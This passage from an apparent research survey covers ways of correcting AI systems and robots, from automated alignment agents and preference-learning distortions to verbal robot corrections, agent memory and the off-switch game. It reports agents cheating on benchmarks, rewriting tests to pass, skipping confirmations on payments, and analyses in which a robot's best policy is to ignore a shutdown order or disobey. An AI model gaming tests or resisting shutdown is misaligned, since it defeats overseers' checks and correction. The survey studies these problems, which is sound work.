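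For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents never optimised for. The repairs worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and, in almost every case, in simulated conversations of up to five turns. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. But the researchers could submit an idea only once, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates the agents' figure.

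These small models already performed imperfectly on the benchmarks, so the researchers did not have to induce faults in them. In a separate test, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours developing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. Trained on about 2,400 examples, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, close to the released model's 72%. The agents had optimised for the same kind of audit that produced those scores, so the scores are weak evidence about how the model responds to cues the audit left out. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the repairs would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, where a model might learn to cheat again.

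A monitor found that the agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. None of these attempts became the reported method for any fault. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Chen and colleagues limit this risk by working on faults that benchmarks can already measure, but a repair that fails only with an untested cue would still pass those benchmarks.

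People may struggle to check the work themselves. Arcadia Impact's *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes runs that each produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes, full of jargon. Those who read through them often misunderstood what the agents had done.

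## Comparisons that made an accurate world model worse

Truthful feedback can make an accurate model worse. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show this in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, using a world model that predicts what will happen when a robot pushes a cube. The judge in their experiment never makes a mistake and the model can represent the right answer, so the error comes from what the training method assumes a comparison means.

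### An accurate model and a truthful judge

In the simulation, a robot arm pushes a 4 cm cube towards a target, past an object it must not touch. The world model is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, small by current standards. Given a description of the layout and the push, it assigns a probability to each of 12 outcomes. Each outcome specifies where the cube ends up, whether there is contact with the protected object and whether the cube drops. Nine of the 12 count as hazards.

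The outcome also depends on friction, a delay in the controls and a small error in the stated gap, none of which is in the model's input. The researchers ran all 80 combinations of these for each push, so they knew the true probability of every outcome. After they trained the model on such probabilities, its hazard predictions for new layouts were off by 2.4 percentage points on average.

They then trained the model further on comparisons. For each comparison, a program drew an outcome from the true probabilities and chose whichever of two candidate outcomes was closer to it. Before this training, for pushes that could end either safely or badly, the model put 0.8% of its probability on outcomes that none of the 80 combinations produced. After 64 comparisons per push, that share was 39% in one run and 43% in another.

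The model's top prediction was still correct about 94% of the time, down from 95%, so a test of only that prediction would have shown almost nothing wrong.

### How an outcome can win without ever happening

Suppose a robot slides a mug across a table. The mug stops in the middle of the table 80% of the time and falls on the floor 20% of the time. It never stops at the edge. The edge is between the middle and the floor, so it is closer to each of them than they are to each other. The judge therefore answers as follows:

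| What really happened | Middle or edge? | Edge or floor? | Middle or floor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug stopped in the middle (80%) | Middle | Edge | Middle |
| Mug fell on the floor (20%) | Edge | Floor | Floor |

Every answer is true, but the edge beats the floor in 80% of the comparisons between them, because the middle is the usual result and the edge is closer to the middle than the floor is.

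Shi and colleagues' training method applies the Bradley-Terry model to the world model's own probabilities. It assumes that outcome $i$ beats outcome $j$ with probability

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p(i)}{p(i) + p(j)}.$$

Under this formula, an outcome with a probability of zero should lose every comparison with one that sometimes happens, but the edge wins many of its comparisons, so training raises its probability. No set of probabilities fits all the answers exactly. Odds of 4 to 1 for the middle over the edge, and 4 to 1 for the edge over the floor, would imply 16 to 1 for the middle over the floor, but the judge favors the middle over the floor by only 4 to 1. The middle column below shows the best compromise if each pair comes up equally often.

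| Outcome | True probability | Bradley-Terry optimum | Optimum when training uses the judge's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 80% | 66% | 80% |
| Edge | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Floor | 20% | 9% | 20% |

The Bradley-Terry optimum has an average training loss of 0.52. A nearly correct model that gave the edge a probability of 0.1% would have a loss of about 2.03, so training would move it away from the truth.

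As with the spill rate of the coffee cups, more data brings the estimate closer to the wrong answer, which here is 25% for the edge. The same thing happened in the experiment, where the probability on outcomes that never occurred was 33% after 16 comparisons per push and between 38% and 43% with 64 or more. Shi and colleagues had calculated before training that the optimum would be 37.9%. Training on the exact expected feedback, which is equivalent to infinitely many comparisons, gave 38.3%.

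### Learning the truth from the same answers

The judge's answers do contain the true probabilities. To recover them, the training method has to take account of how the judge decides. For each label $u$ the judge might give, it adds up the probabilities of all the outcomes that would have led to that label:

$$P(u) = \sum_{y} p(y)\,\mathbf{1}\{J(i,j,y) = u\}.$$

Here $J(i,j,y)$ is the label the judge gives to the pair $i$ and $j$ when the outcome is $y$. In the mug example, the middle beats the edge only when the mug stops in the middle, so the middle's win rate against the edge, 80%, equals its probability. The floor beats the edge only when the mug falls, so the floor's probability is 20%. If the mug ever stopped at the edge, the judge would call the middle and the floor a tie. There are no ties, so the edge's probability is zero.

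When trained this way on the same 64 comparisons per push, the world model put only 0.5% or 0.6% of its probability on outcomes that never occurred, which rules out the comparisons themselves as the cause. In a further control, the model trained on outcomes drawn from its own predictions and put 1.1% of its probability on such outcomes, which rules out continued training as well.

Shi and colleagues regard the method as a diagnostic tool because it needs the judge's exact rule. Someone asked which of two descriptions is more realistic cannot supply such a rule, and the researchers did not test the method with a rule the developer had estimated. A judge who knows what happened could also report the outcome directly, and training on outcomes left 0.4% in the wrong place. Comparisons are more tempting when outcomes are rare and hard to count, but the resulting probabilities are also hard to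 check in those cases.

### What the wrong probabilities cost

For one push, the true chance of a hazard was 20%, but after Bradley-Terry training on comparisons, the model predicted 36.7%. The robot would push only if the predicted chance was 23% or lower, a threshold the researchers had chosen for the original model before that training. Because the new prediction was above the threshold, the robot did not make a push that it should have made.

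Such refusals rose from 1.7% of cases to about 13%. If a successful push earns 100 points and a hazard loses 300, the original model averaged 13.2 points per decision, the model trained with Bradley-Terry 10.3, and the one trained with the judge's rule 13.4. On layouts the models had not trained on, the gap between the two training methods was smaller, at 1.3 to 1.8 points.

Choosing a new threshold for the distorted model removed this loss, because the model still ranked the pushes by risk fairly well. It earned 13.1 points with a threshold of 42% in one run and 13.4 points with a threshold of 46% in the other. But the researchers needed the true outcomes of some extra layouts to choose these thresholds, and comparisons were supposed to make such data unnecessary.

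A new threshold doesn't help when the robot has to choose among several pushes, because training inflated the probabilities of some pushes more than others for the same layout. The robot therefore lost 5 to 6 more points by choosing badly than it did with the judge-aware model.

The loss also depended on which outcomes gained probability. Four of the 12 outcomes were physically impossible, such as a cube that had dropped below the table top and was also resting on the table. All four counted as hazards, and together they received about half of the misplaced probability. When the researchers removed them and repeated the training, 27% to 30% of the probability still went to outcomes that never occurred. But the average loss at the old threshold was only 0.6 points, and the six runs varied too much to show that it was above zero.

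Extra caution can even help. When the researchers raised the penalty for a hazard from three times the value of a success to nine times, the Bradley-Terry model did better than the judge-aware one after 64 comparisons per push, though both did worse than the original model. The Bradley-Terry model did not consistently keep this advantage when given more comparisons.

In the mug example, the error is dangerous because the model underestimates the risk. The predicted chance of a hazard falls from 20% to 9% if a mug at the edge counts as safe, and rises to 34% if it counts as a hazard. Shi and colleagues did not test whether their training could produce an underestimate, but it is arithmetically possible.

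### How far the result reaches

The experiment used one task described in text, one language model and one simulated judge. The starting model was accurate only when layouts differed in the gap to the protected object. When the distance to the table's edge varied, it did little better than a constant guess, so the researchers left those layouts out of the main experiments. They also trained without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, and that penalty might have limited the damage.

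In that setting, the shift persisted with five ways of choosing the pairs, on layouts the model had not trained on, and with 252 combinations of friction, delay and gap instead of 80. The optimum depends on the true probabilities, the choice of pairs and the judge's rule, but not on the model. So a world model that reads camera images would have the same optimum, though nobody has shown that training would reach it.

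The result does not mean that Bradley-Terry training is wrong for reward models. Winning comparisons is evidence of how much people like something, which is what a reward is supposed to measure, but not of how often it happens. Reward models do have a related problem, though, which researchers had identified three years earlier.

### When the reason for an answer is hidden

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study hidden context, their term for anything that affects people's answers but isn't in the reward model's input. Examples are who is answering, what instructions they had and what mood they were in. They prove that if every pair of options is equally likely to be compared, Bradley-Terry training ranks the options by their average win rate, whatever the hidden context, as it did with the three replies that people compared with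 uneven attention. The Borda count, a voting rule, ranks candidates the same way.

For the mug, the hidden context is what really happened. Against the other two outcomes, the middle wins 80% of its comparisons on average, the edge 50% and the floor 20%. Training therefore ranks the edge above the floor, even though the mug sometimes falls and never stops at the edge. Shi and colleagues extend this result from the order of the options to their probabilities. In their main experiment, most candidates came from the model's own predictions, so some pairs were more likely than others. In 107 of 153 cases, even the order then differed from the order of average win rates.

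With reward models, a slight preference held by many people can outweigh a strong need of a few. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning it is worth 3.2 points per user on average, but users prefer it in only 20% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

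Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone. If the grant were worth only 2 points to the poorer students, for example, everyone would make the same choices, but mentioning it would do more harm than good on average. Bradley-Terry training still gets the order right if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, as when people are simply careless. A user who knows how the votes add up can also sometimes get a better result by misreporting her preferences.

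The proposed remedy has the reward model predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign to the developer that people may be judging the reply by different standards. The method was tested on data in which half the comparisons rewarded helpfulness and the other half harmlessness, with no labels to show which was which. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher on 25% of prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. The rate fell to 13% with one version of the new model, when each reply was given a score near the bottom of its range. That version's accuracy at judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model.

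### Describing how the world works

People can also correct a world model by describing how the world behaves, which the workers in the ReQueST experiments could not do. *Language-Guided World Models* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of telling a robot that the floor is slippery. Once its world model includes that fact, the robot can plan more carefully for every object it carries. Without a shared world model, someone would have to correct the robot's behaviour in each task separately.

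The test used a simple game on a 10 × 10 grid. The player has to collect a message and take it to a goal without touching an enemy. Three characters, such as a mage, a whale and an aeroplane, serve as the message, the goal and the enemy, and each one chases the player, runs away or stays still. A manual describes each character in one sentence. The world model learns to match each sentence to the right character and to predict what that character will do.

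The agent could not play the test games beforehand. It practised only in games simulated by its world model, while a program acting as an expert showed it better moves. The researchers compared this world model with one that could not take the manual as input. The maximum score is 1.5.

| Test games | Average score without the manual | Average score with the manual |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar characters in new groups | 0.75 | 1.01 |
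| Familiar groups with new roles or movements | −0.41 | 0.96 |
| New groups with new roles or movements | −0.21 | 0.62 |

The manual mattered most when a character behaved differently than it had in earlier games. In one game, the model without the manual relied on patterns from those earlier games, so it treated a whale carrying the message as an enemy.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent could show its imagined plan to a person before acting, who could then correct the world model if the plan was based on a mistake. But their test used manuals instead of feedback from a person. They also acknowledge that the games in the test are much simpler than the real world.

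A later agent, described in *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (Nguyen and Lee, 2025), went further, scoring 1.16 on the hardest games without help from an expert. In a related set of games, however, the agent trained on only one combination of movements, with one character chasing, one fleeing and one standing still. It won 97% of new games with that combination but only 52% when the combination changed, even though the manual described the change.

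*WoW* (2025) applies written descriptions to realistic video. When the text describes a jacket as made of stone, the model predicts that the robot will fail to lift it. This was one of a few selected demonstrations, which don't show how often such predictions are right.

### Correcting predictions by observation

A robot can also correct its predictions without any help, by comparing them with what happens. An, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy*, do this without changing the world model's parameters. The robot keeps a running record $e_t$ of its recent errors and adds a fraction $\kappa$ of it to the next prediction:

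$$\hat z_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t) + \kappa e_t, \qquad e_{t+1} = (1-\kappa)\,e_t + d_t.$$

Here $f(z_t, a_t)$ is the world model's original prediction from the current state and action, and $d_t$ is the difference between what happened and that prediction.

Suppose the world model predicts that each push will move a mug 10 cm, but the table is smooth and the mug moves 12 cm. With $\kappa$ at 0.5, the robot predicts 10 cm for the first push, then 11, 11.5 and 11.75, so the error halves each time. An and colleagues prove that the error shrinks to zero if the world model's own mistake stays within some limit and settles to a constant.

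If the model's mistake changes, the correction can make predictions worse for a while. Suppose the robot has learned to expect a push to move the mug 12 cm, and the mug then reaches a tablecloth, where a push moves it only 8 cm. The corrected prediction is off by 4 cm, while the original would have been off by 2 cm.

The method reduced prediction error by 65% and 76% in two tasks on a real robot that started from unfamiliar positions. In simulation, it reduced the error by 48% when the lighting had changed but by only 7% when the camera images were noisy. This fits the theory, because a change in lighting persists over time and random noise does not.

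On the real robot, success at picking up a peach and putting it in a box rose from 40% to 80%, and success at opening a drawer rose from 20% to 70%. Each figure comes from 20 attempts. The full system also used its predictions to steer the robot and gave more weight to what the robot could control, so the correction accounts for only part of these gains. Its own effect is clearer in three simulated tasks. Steering with corrected instead of uncorrected predictions raised success from 22% to 32% in one and from 46% to 54% in another, and made no difference in the third.

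The record of errors starts afresh in each run. Like a pilot's override, it leaves the underlying model as it was.

In *PhysiCalWorld* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026), the robot briefly handles the objects in a scene before it starts work. A network turns a recording of this handling into a compact summary of properties that aren't directly visible, such as friction or weight distribution. The world model uses that summary in all its later predictions. This method also leaves the world model's parameters unchanged, but the robot still has to touch objects to learn these properties.

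### What a person can add

A robot carrying coffee over a wet floor learns that the floor is slippery by slipping. Someone who has just mopped the floor can warn the robot beforehand. She can also tell it about rare events it has never recorded, or a crack in the cup that its camera can't see. And she can tell it whether the whole kitchen is wet or just one tile, which it can't learn from a single slip.

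Observation is better than verbal correction for measuring. A person can say that a table is smooth, but is unlikely to know that a mug sliding across it will travel 12 cm instead of 10. *Goal Force* (2026) offers some evidence of this limit. Its video model can take forces as a separate input as well as in words. In a comparison judged by 40 people, it followed the intended forces better than versions that had only a written description, such as one ball hitting another "with very strong force to the left".

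The two sources can complement each other. She can warn the robot about the wet floor, and the robot can then measure how far it slides. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) combines observations with varying amounts of written description, from none to a full account of the task. Its main experiments all use the full account, which a busy person may not have time to write.

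A description can also be wrong, and if a robot believes everything it is told, a single false sentence could make an accurate world model worse. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) therefore lets observations update a robot's beliefs directly but treats a spoken correction as a hypothesis until the robot has evidence for or against it.

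## Spoken and written corrections to robots and agents

A person can name a fault directly in a sentence, but the robot still has to turn the words into different movements. Vision-language-action models have learned to follow instructions for whole tasks, not comments on how a task is going.

### Failures that one sentence can fix

In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) studied two such models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. Both had been trained on 40 simulated household tasks, and the researchers ran them on 90 others. One annotator then sorted the instructions that led to failures into four kinds.

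| What went wrong | Example | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the task | Takes the bowl in the middle of the image, not the middle of the row | 47% | 50% |
| Picked the wrong object | Takes a can when the instruction was to take the milk | 25% | 22% |
| Misjudged a movement | Grasps a few centimetres too shallow | 23% | 22% |
| Abandoned the plan | Completes the first step but not the second | 5% | 7% |

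Only when the robot misjudges a movement does it have the right object and the right plan. Kwon and colleagues designed their correction for that case. A person watches a video of the failed attempt and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". GPT-5 mini, a small language model, converts each clause into a direction, a size and a time window. During the next attempt, the robot adds the result to its policy's own actions:

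$$a_t^{\text{corr}} = a_t + \delta_t .$$

Here $a_t$ is the action the policy chose at time $t$, and $\delta_t$ is the correction, which is zero outside the window. "More" means 50% to 80% of the largest step the controller allows. The policy's parameters stay the same, and the policy finishes the task by itself. In one simulated task, a half-second downward nudge freed an arm that otherwise stayed stuck at a drawer until time ran out.

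On a real arm, π0.5 had scored 95% at picking up and placing objects. After the researchers moved the robot's base, it succeeded in only 10 of 30 attempts in each of two tests with familiar objects, and in 2 of 30 with a new object. With corrections, it succeeded in all 30 attempts in both tests with familiar objects and in 24 of 30 with the new object. Each correction was a sentence that took 40 to 80 seconds to write and was used for ten attempts. The robot failed every time at folding a shirt and stacking boxes, with or without a correction, because it could not complete the steps.

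In simulation, the researchers replayed corrections only on attempts that had failed. With corrections, 65 of 139 failed attempts succeeded on the training tasks, as did 33 of 328 on the new tasks, where only four instructions had corrections. Some of these attempts might have succeeded on a second try without corrections, but the researchers did not test this.

Replaying a correction on every attempt is riskier. If the robot fails a share $p$ of the time without it, and the correction rescues a share $\rho$ of the failures but spoils a share $\beta$ of the successes, the success rate changes by

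$$\Delta = p\,\rho - (1-p)\,\beta .$$

In a task with a mug and a microwave, the robot failed 9 of 50 attempts without correction. The correction turned 5 of those failures into successes but made 8 of the 41 successful attempts fail, so successes fell from 41 to 38. On the real arm, uncorrected runs mostly failed, and in the same way, so there were few successes for the correction to undo.

Kwon and colleagues state, "Nothing is learned." A person must give a new sentence for every new task or change of setting. These sentences cannot express "the other bowl" because they can only specify movements.

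### Reacting to feedback without following it

The alternative is to give the sentence to the policy itself. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested in *RoboThink* whether a policy then does what the sentence means. They added a fixed error to every movement command in a simulator, which might, for example, make the hand keep drifting left. An AI agent, usually Claude Opus 5.5, compared the commanded movements with the actual ones and estimated the drift. A template turned this estimate into feedback such as "push right, slightly", and no person wrote any of the feedback.

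The main policy, Fast-WAM, has a video module that represents how the scene is likely to unfold and an action module that turns this into movement. Before the policy had moved, the researchers gave it feedback about a drift and measured how its first planned movement changed. They then gave it the opposite feedback, and the plan changed in the same direction as before.

The policy had reacted to the presence of extra text, not its meaning. Comparing its plans with and without feedback would not have revealed this, because the plans did change. The extra text also lowered the success rate. When there was no drift, a 38-word note with no useful content cut it from 96% to 51%. Under a random drift, accurate feedback in the prompt cut it from 42% to 16%.

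### Training a policy to use the words

The remedy starts with DAgger, with the AI agent in the role of the expert. The robot practises under various drifts, and its training target is its own plan $a$ minus the agent's estimate of the drift, $\hat\delta$:

$$a' = a - \hat\delta .$$

If the policy plans to move 5 cm to the right and the agent estimates a drift of 1 cm to the left, the target is 6 cm to the right. But the policy sees each situation with only one feedback sentence, so it could learn to associate the camera image with 6 cm and ignore the sentence.

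Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the feedback in half of the training examples with feedback about a different drift, and changed the target to match. The same image could now be paired with feedback about a drift of 2 cm to the right and a target of 3 cm. Only the feedback distinguishes this example from the original, so the policy has to use it. They also marked the feedback as separate from the instruction and sent it only to the action module, because it distorted the video module's representation of the scene.

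| Training | Success under a constant drift | Success under a random drift |
|---|---|---|
| None, no feedback | 9% | 42% |
| None, feedback in the prompt | 0% | 16% |
| DAgger, feedback to both modules | 2% | 42% |
| DAgger, feedback to the action module only | 22% | 53% |
| The same, with feedback marked as separate | 47% | 56% |
| The same, with swapped feedback | 82% | 80% |
| The same, with eight times as many practice runs | 87% | 84% |

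The researchers also measured how closely the change in the plan matched the feedback, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. DAgger alone scored 0.58 and the full method scored 0.95. After training with the full method, opposite feedback reversed the change. When there was no drift, the agent succeeded 89% of the time instead of 96%, because it sometimes reported a drift that wasn't there.

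This training taught the policy how to use feedback, but the policy does not retain individual corrections. If the same drift appears in the next run, the agent has to diagnose it again.

A correction can also change the goal, as when a user says "the milk, not the butter" after the robot has set off. The trained policy completed the new task only 7% of the time when given the right instruction at that point, because the half-finished task had left the robot in unfamiliar positions. Zhang and colleagues had the robot first retrace its movements with the gripper open, which raised success to 91% without further training. This would not help with spilled coffee, for example, because it works only if reversing the movements restores the scene.

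### Who can write a useful correction

The two studies differ on whether the corrections need to come from a person. Kwon and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini to watch the same videos and write the same kind of correction. The model rescued none of the failed attempts in up to ten tries per failure. They suggest that people contribute a sense of how large the miss was and when it happened.

But GPT-5 mini had only the video and a simple prompt. In *RoboThink*, the agent also received a table of commanded and actual movements. Under a constant drift, a language model that saw the table but no images raised the success rate from 9% to 78%. A steady drift is easier to diagnose than a single bad grasp, but GPT-5 mini may have lacked measurements more than human judgement.

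In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent wrote a program for a real robot and revised it after each correction. Across eight tasks, the final programs succeeded 81% of the time on average when an expert gave the corrections and 38% when a vision-language model did. The expert's and the model's corrections worked equally well for putting a banana on a plate, but with a baseball, the expert's led to ten successes in ten attempts and the model's to four. A person knows that a ball may slip unless the gripper closes slowly, but this is hard to see in an image.

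### Checking a claim before acting on it

In the work described so far, every correction from a person has been sincere and roughly right. *Knowing When to Yield* considers an agent whose user may be mistaken about a fact. The agent classes the user's claim as confirmed or contradicted by what it has observed, or as unknown. It accepts confirmed claims and rejects contradicted ones. For an unknown claim, it compares the expected costs of accepting it, rejecting it, checking for itself and asking the user.

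In one simulated household task, the user says that a saltshaker is in a particular cabinet. The agent has no evidence and puts the probability at 50%. A wrong decision loses 1 point, so accepting or rejecting the claim now would lose 0.5 points on average. The penalty is 0.25 points for asking and 0.10 for looking, so the agent goes to the cabinet. The cabinet is closed, so the agent still can't tell whether the claim is true. It opens the cabinet, finds a glass bottle and a plate, and rejects the claim. It concludes only that the saltshaker is not in this cabinet, since it has not seen inside the others.

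The experiments paired each true claim with a false one about another place the agent could reach. An agent that accepted every claim was correct half the time, as was one that rejected every claim. In 340 scenarios, the agent that checked claims accepted all 170 true ones. It rejected 164 of the false ones and replaced the other six with the correct location after asking the user. A version that assumed the user's answers were always reliable made wrong decisions in 7.6% of scenarios.

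The agent can check less often if it knows where objects usually are. In these 340 scenarios, 1 point was deducted for each action and 6 for a wrong decision. If past games make a claim 90% likely, accepting it loses 0.6 points on average, which is less than the agent would lose by taking one step to look. An agent that used such knowledge made four errors in the 340 scenarios and four more in a second set of 308. In the second set, an agent that relied on the same knowledge without looking or asking made 32 errors.

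No people took part, and the text-only simulator always gave a complete list of what was in a cabinet. Every version of the agent eventually finished every task, so believing a false claim only wasted time. Half of the claims were false, which is probably far more than a real household robot would hear. The method also covers only facts, so the robot couldn't use it to check a preference, such as whether the woman at the table minds how close the cup is to her.

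Language models often have nothing to inspect either. *Not One Belief* (2026) finds that challenging a model's answer without offering another makes the model abandon correct answers but does not fix wrong ones. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests for the same weakness in agents that use tools, by measuring the damage they do when a user wrongly complains about finished work.

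### What a robot gains by keeping corrections

If a robot discards a correction after using it once, the correction can do harm only once, but people have to keep repeating it. Chen and colleagues' system instead turns each correction into a short written rule or piece of code and includes it in the coding agent's input for later tasks. Six participants first taught a robot to stand a cup on a table. With the rules from an earlier session, the robot requested 0.83 corrections per trial, down from 4.67. The robot then had to stand a box on a shelf without further help. It succeeded for four of the six participants when it had the rules from the cup task, and for none when it had no stored rules.

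The two participants whose robots failed were among the three who had given only one correction. If a grasp happened to work the first time, nobody corrected it, so the robot had no rule to use when a similar grasp failed later.

As a store of corrections grows, it needs to be organized. In *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills*, Christie, Dai and colleagues (2026) collected 224 corrections in everyday language from 20 people across 20 simulated tasks. Their system groups related corrections, condenses them and removes any that conflict with code that has worked. It succeeded 78% of the time on five new tasks. Without the grouping, it retrieved irrelevant advice when pouring from a can, and success on that task fell from 100% to 40%. On a real arm, where people could correct it up to five times per attempt, overall success fell only from 88% to 84% without the grouping, so new corrections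 may compensate for a disorganized store.

### When a stored correction spreads too far

A correction stored by a software agent can do more damage than the irrelevant advice that made the robot fail at pouring. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent wrote itself a note. In a new session, the agent loaded the note and faced a simulated high-stakes task, such as changing where a large payment would go. Each task contained a problem that the agent would have caught by checking.

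The user had been right about the chores but had not mentioned payments. Without a note, agents acted without the necessary check less than 1% of the time. With a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66% to 81% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task.

Liang and colleagues separate two causes of unsafe actions. An agent can write a note that is broader than the instruction, which happened with 93% of 599 notes. It can also apply a memory too broadly when it acts. To isolate the second cause, they gave agents the original conversation instead of a note, which preserved the context exactly. The rate of unsafe actions still rose to between 10% and 60%.

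Agents also overgeneralized from other reasonable requests. After users complained that uncritical feedback had hurt them, Opus 4.7's notes led it to report flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. After agents correctly updated some outdated software tests, their notes made them more willing to rewrite tests to pass them. On a benchmark where passing requires violating the specification, Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% to 74%.

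Suppose an agent later handles 990 chores and 10 payments, and each confirmation takes the user 30 seconds. Never asking about the chores saves her more than eight hours. Skipping the payment confirmations too saves only five more minutes, and if one payment in ten contains an error that she would have caught, about one bad payment goes through. A note that covers only chores saves nearly as much time and still lets her catch the bad payment.

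Language models and agents can apply a correction too broadly. *RLVF* (2024) reports that language models trained on written feedback also applied it to prompts where it was irrelevant. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) includes cases in which an agent applies one user's preference to other people or to a shared decision. One response is to decide how widely a correction applies before storing it. *MindMemOS* (2026) sorts corrections into those for the current task, those for a particular kind of situation and those that should last, and it does not store the first kind in long-term memory.

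Agents can also ignore a correction that does apply. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested six models on preferences taken from real coding sessions. The models followed 32% of these preferences with no record of past corrections, 42.5% with a common memory system called Mem0, and 55% with every rule written in the prompt. Some agents repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it.

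Compliance reached 70% when each rule included the conditions for applying it and a check on the agent's work. *TellOnce* builds such rules from users' corrections and leaves a rule inactive if its scope is unclear. On one benchmark with simulated users, its agents violated 35% to 69% of applicable preferences in later tasks, depending on the model, compared with 83% to 96% for Mem0. The system uses both the new task and the stored text to decide whether a rule applies, and the user's latest instruction overrides the rule.

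## When a machine's own model decides whether to obey

A robot that doubts what its user says about where a saltshaker is can open the cabinet and look. If she tells it to stop, it cannot check her order this way, because only she knows what she wants. It can simply obey, or it can treat the order as evidence about her wishes and work out whether stopping would serve them, in which case her ability to correct the robot depends on the robot's own model.

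### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that aims to benefit a person but is unsure what she wants. The robot is considering an action and has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing her off switch. It can announce the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0 points.

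Suppose the coffee robot might throw away some papers to make room for the cup. It estimates a 70% chance that the papers are rubbish, in which case clearing them is worth 4 points to her, and a 30% chance that they are her notes, in which case she loses 6 points. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1 point on average. If the robot waits and she always decides correctly, she lets it throw away rubbish and stops it from throwing away notes, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 points on average. The difference of 1.8 points is the average harm she prevents.

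If $U$ is the action's value to her, the robot's incentive to wait for a person who never errs is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}.$$

The gain from waiting is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the robot is certain that the papers are rubbish, acting and waiting are both worth 4 points, so it has no reason to prefer waiting.

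The result depends on her choice being informative. If she tossed a coin to decide whether to switch the robot off, waiting would be worth only half a point, and the robot would do better to act at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a lightning strike, which stops the robot without giving it any information about its plan.

### When the person makes mistakes

People sometimes press the switch when they shouldn't, or fail to press it when they should. The table shows the value of the robot's choices at two levels of confidence.

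| Robot's confidence that the papers are rubbish | Act at once | Wait, if she never errs | Wait, if she errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.00 | 2.80 | 2.34 |
| 99% | 3.90 | 3.96 | 3.56 |

If the robot is 70% confident, it should wait for its human overseer unless she errs more than 39% of the time. At 99% confidence, that limit falls to 1.5%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not give the toddler an off switch, because it has fairly good information about what it should do and he is a poor judge of its driving.

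When the robot's belief about $U$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the incentive becomes

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\, P(C).$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ is how quickly her chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and $P(C)$ is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her information, and the second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

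A designer can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then have no basis for choosing which action to propose. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

A well-meaning robot may also resist because it knows something the person doesn't. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports that Garber and colleagues found this when they added private information to the game. For example, if the robot can see that the papers are last week's newspaper and the woman can't, her decision is less useful to it.

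The original game also ends after one decision. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* considers a version with 100 rounds, in which one action loses 1 point and another gains 1. (The game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, a framework in which a robot learns a person's goal by interacting with them.) The robot proposes the bad action, and the person tells it to shut down. If it obeys, it earns nothing more, but it can earn up to 99 points by staying on and proposing the other action, so its best policy is to ignore the person.

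Giving her a third reply, "wait", removes this incentive. A shutdown order then implies that the robot has nothing better to propose. But the robot would still have to ask before each action, even picking up a mug, and people would soon tire of this. If interrupting her has a downside, the robot sometimes acts without asking under the best policy.

### Why disobedience can help

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, consider orders of every kind. At each step the person orders an action. The robot uses all her orders so far to estimate how much she cares about each feature, then takes the action that its estimate ranks highest, whether or not she ordered it. The "autonomy advantage" is the extra reward this earns compared with following her orders literally:

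$$\text{advantage} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{robot's action}) - R(\text{ordered action})\big].$$

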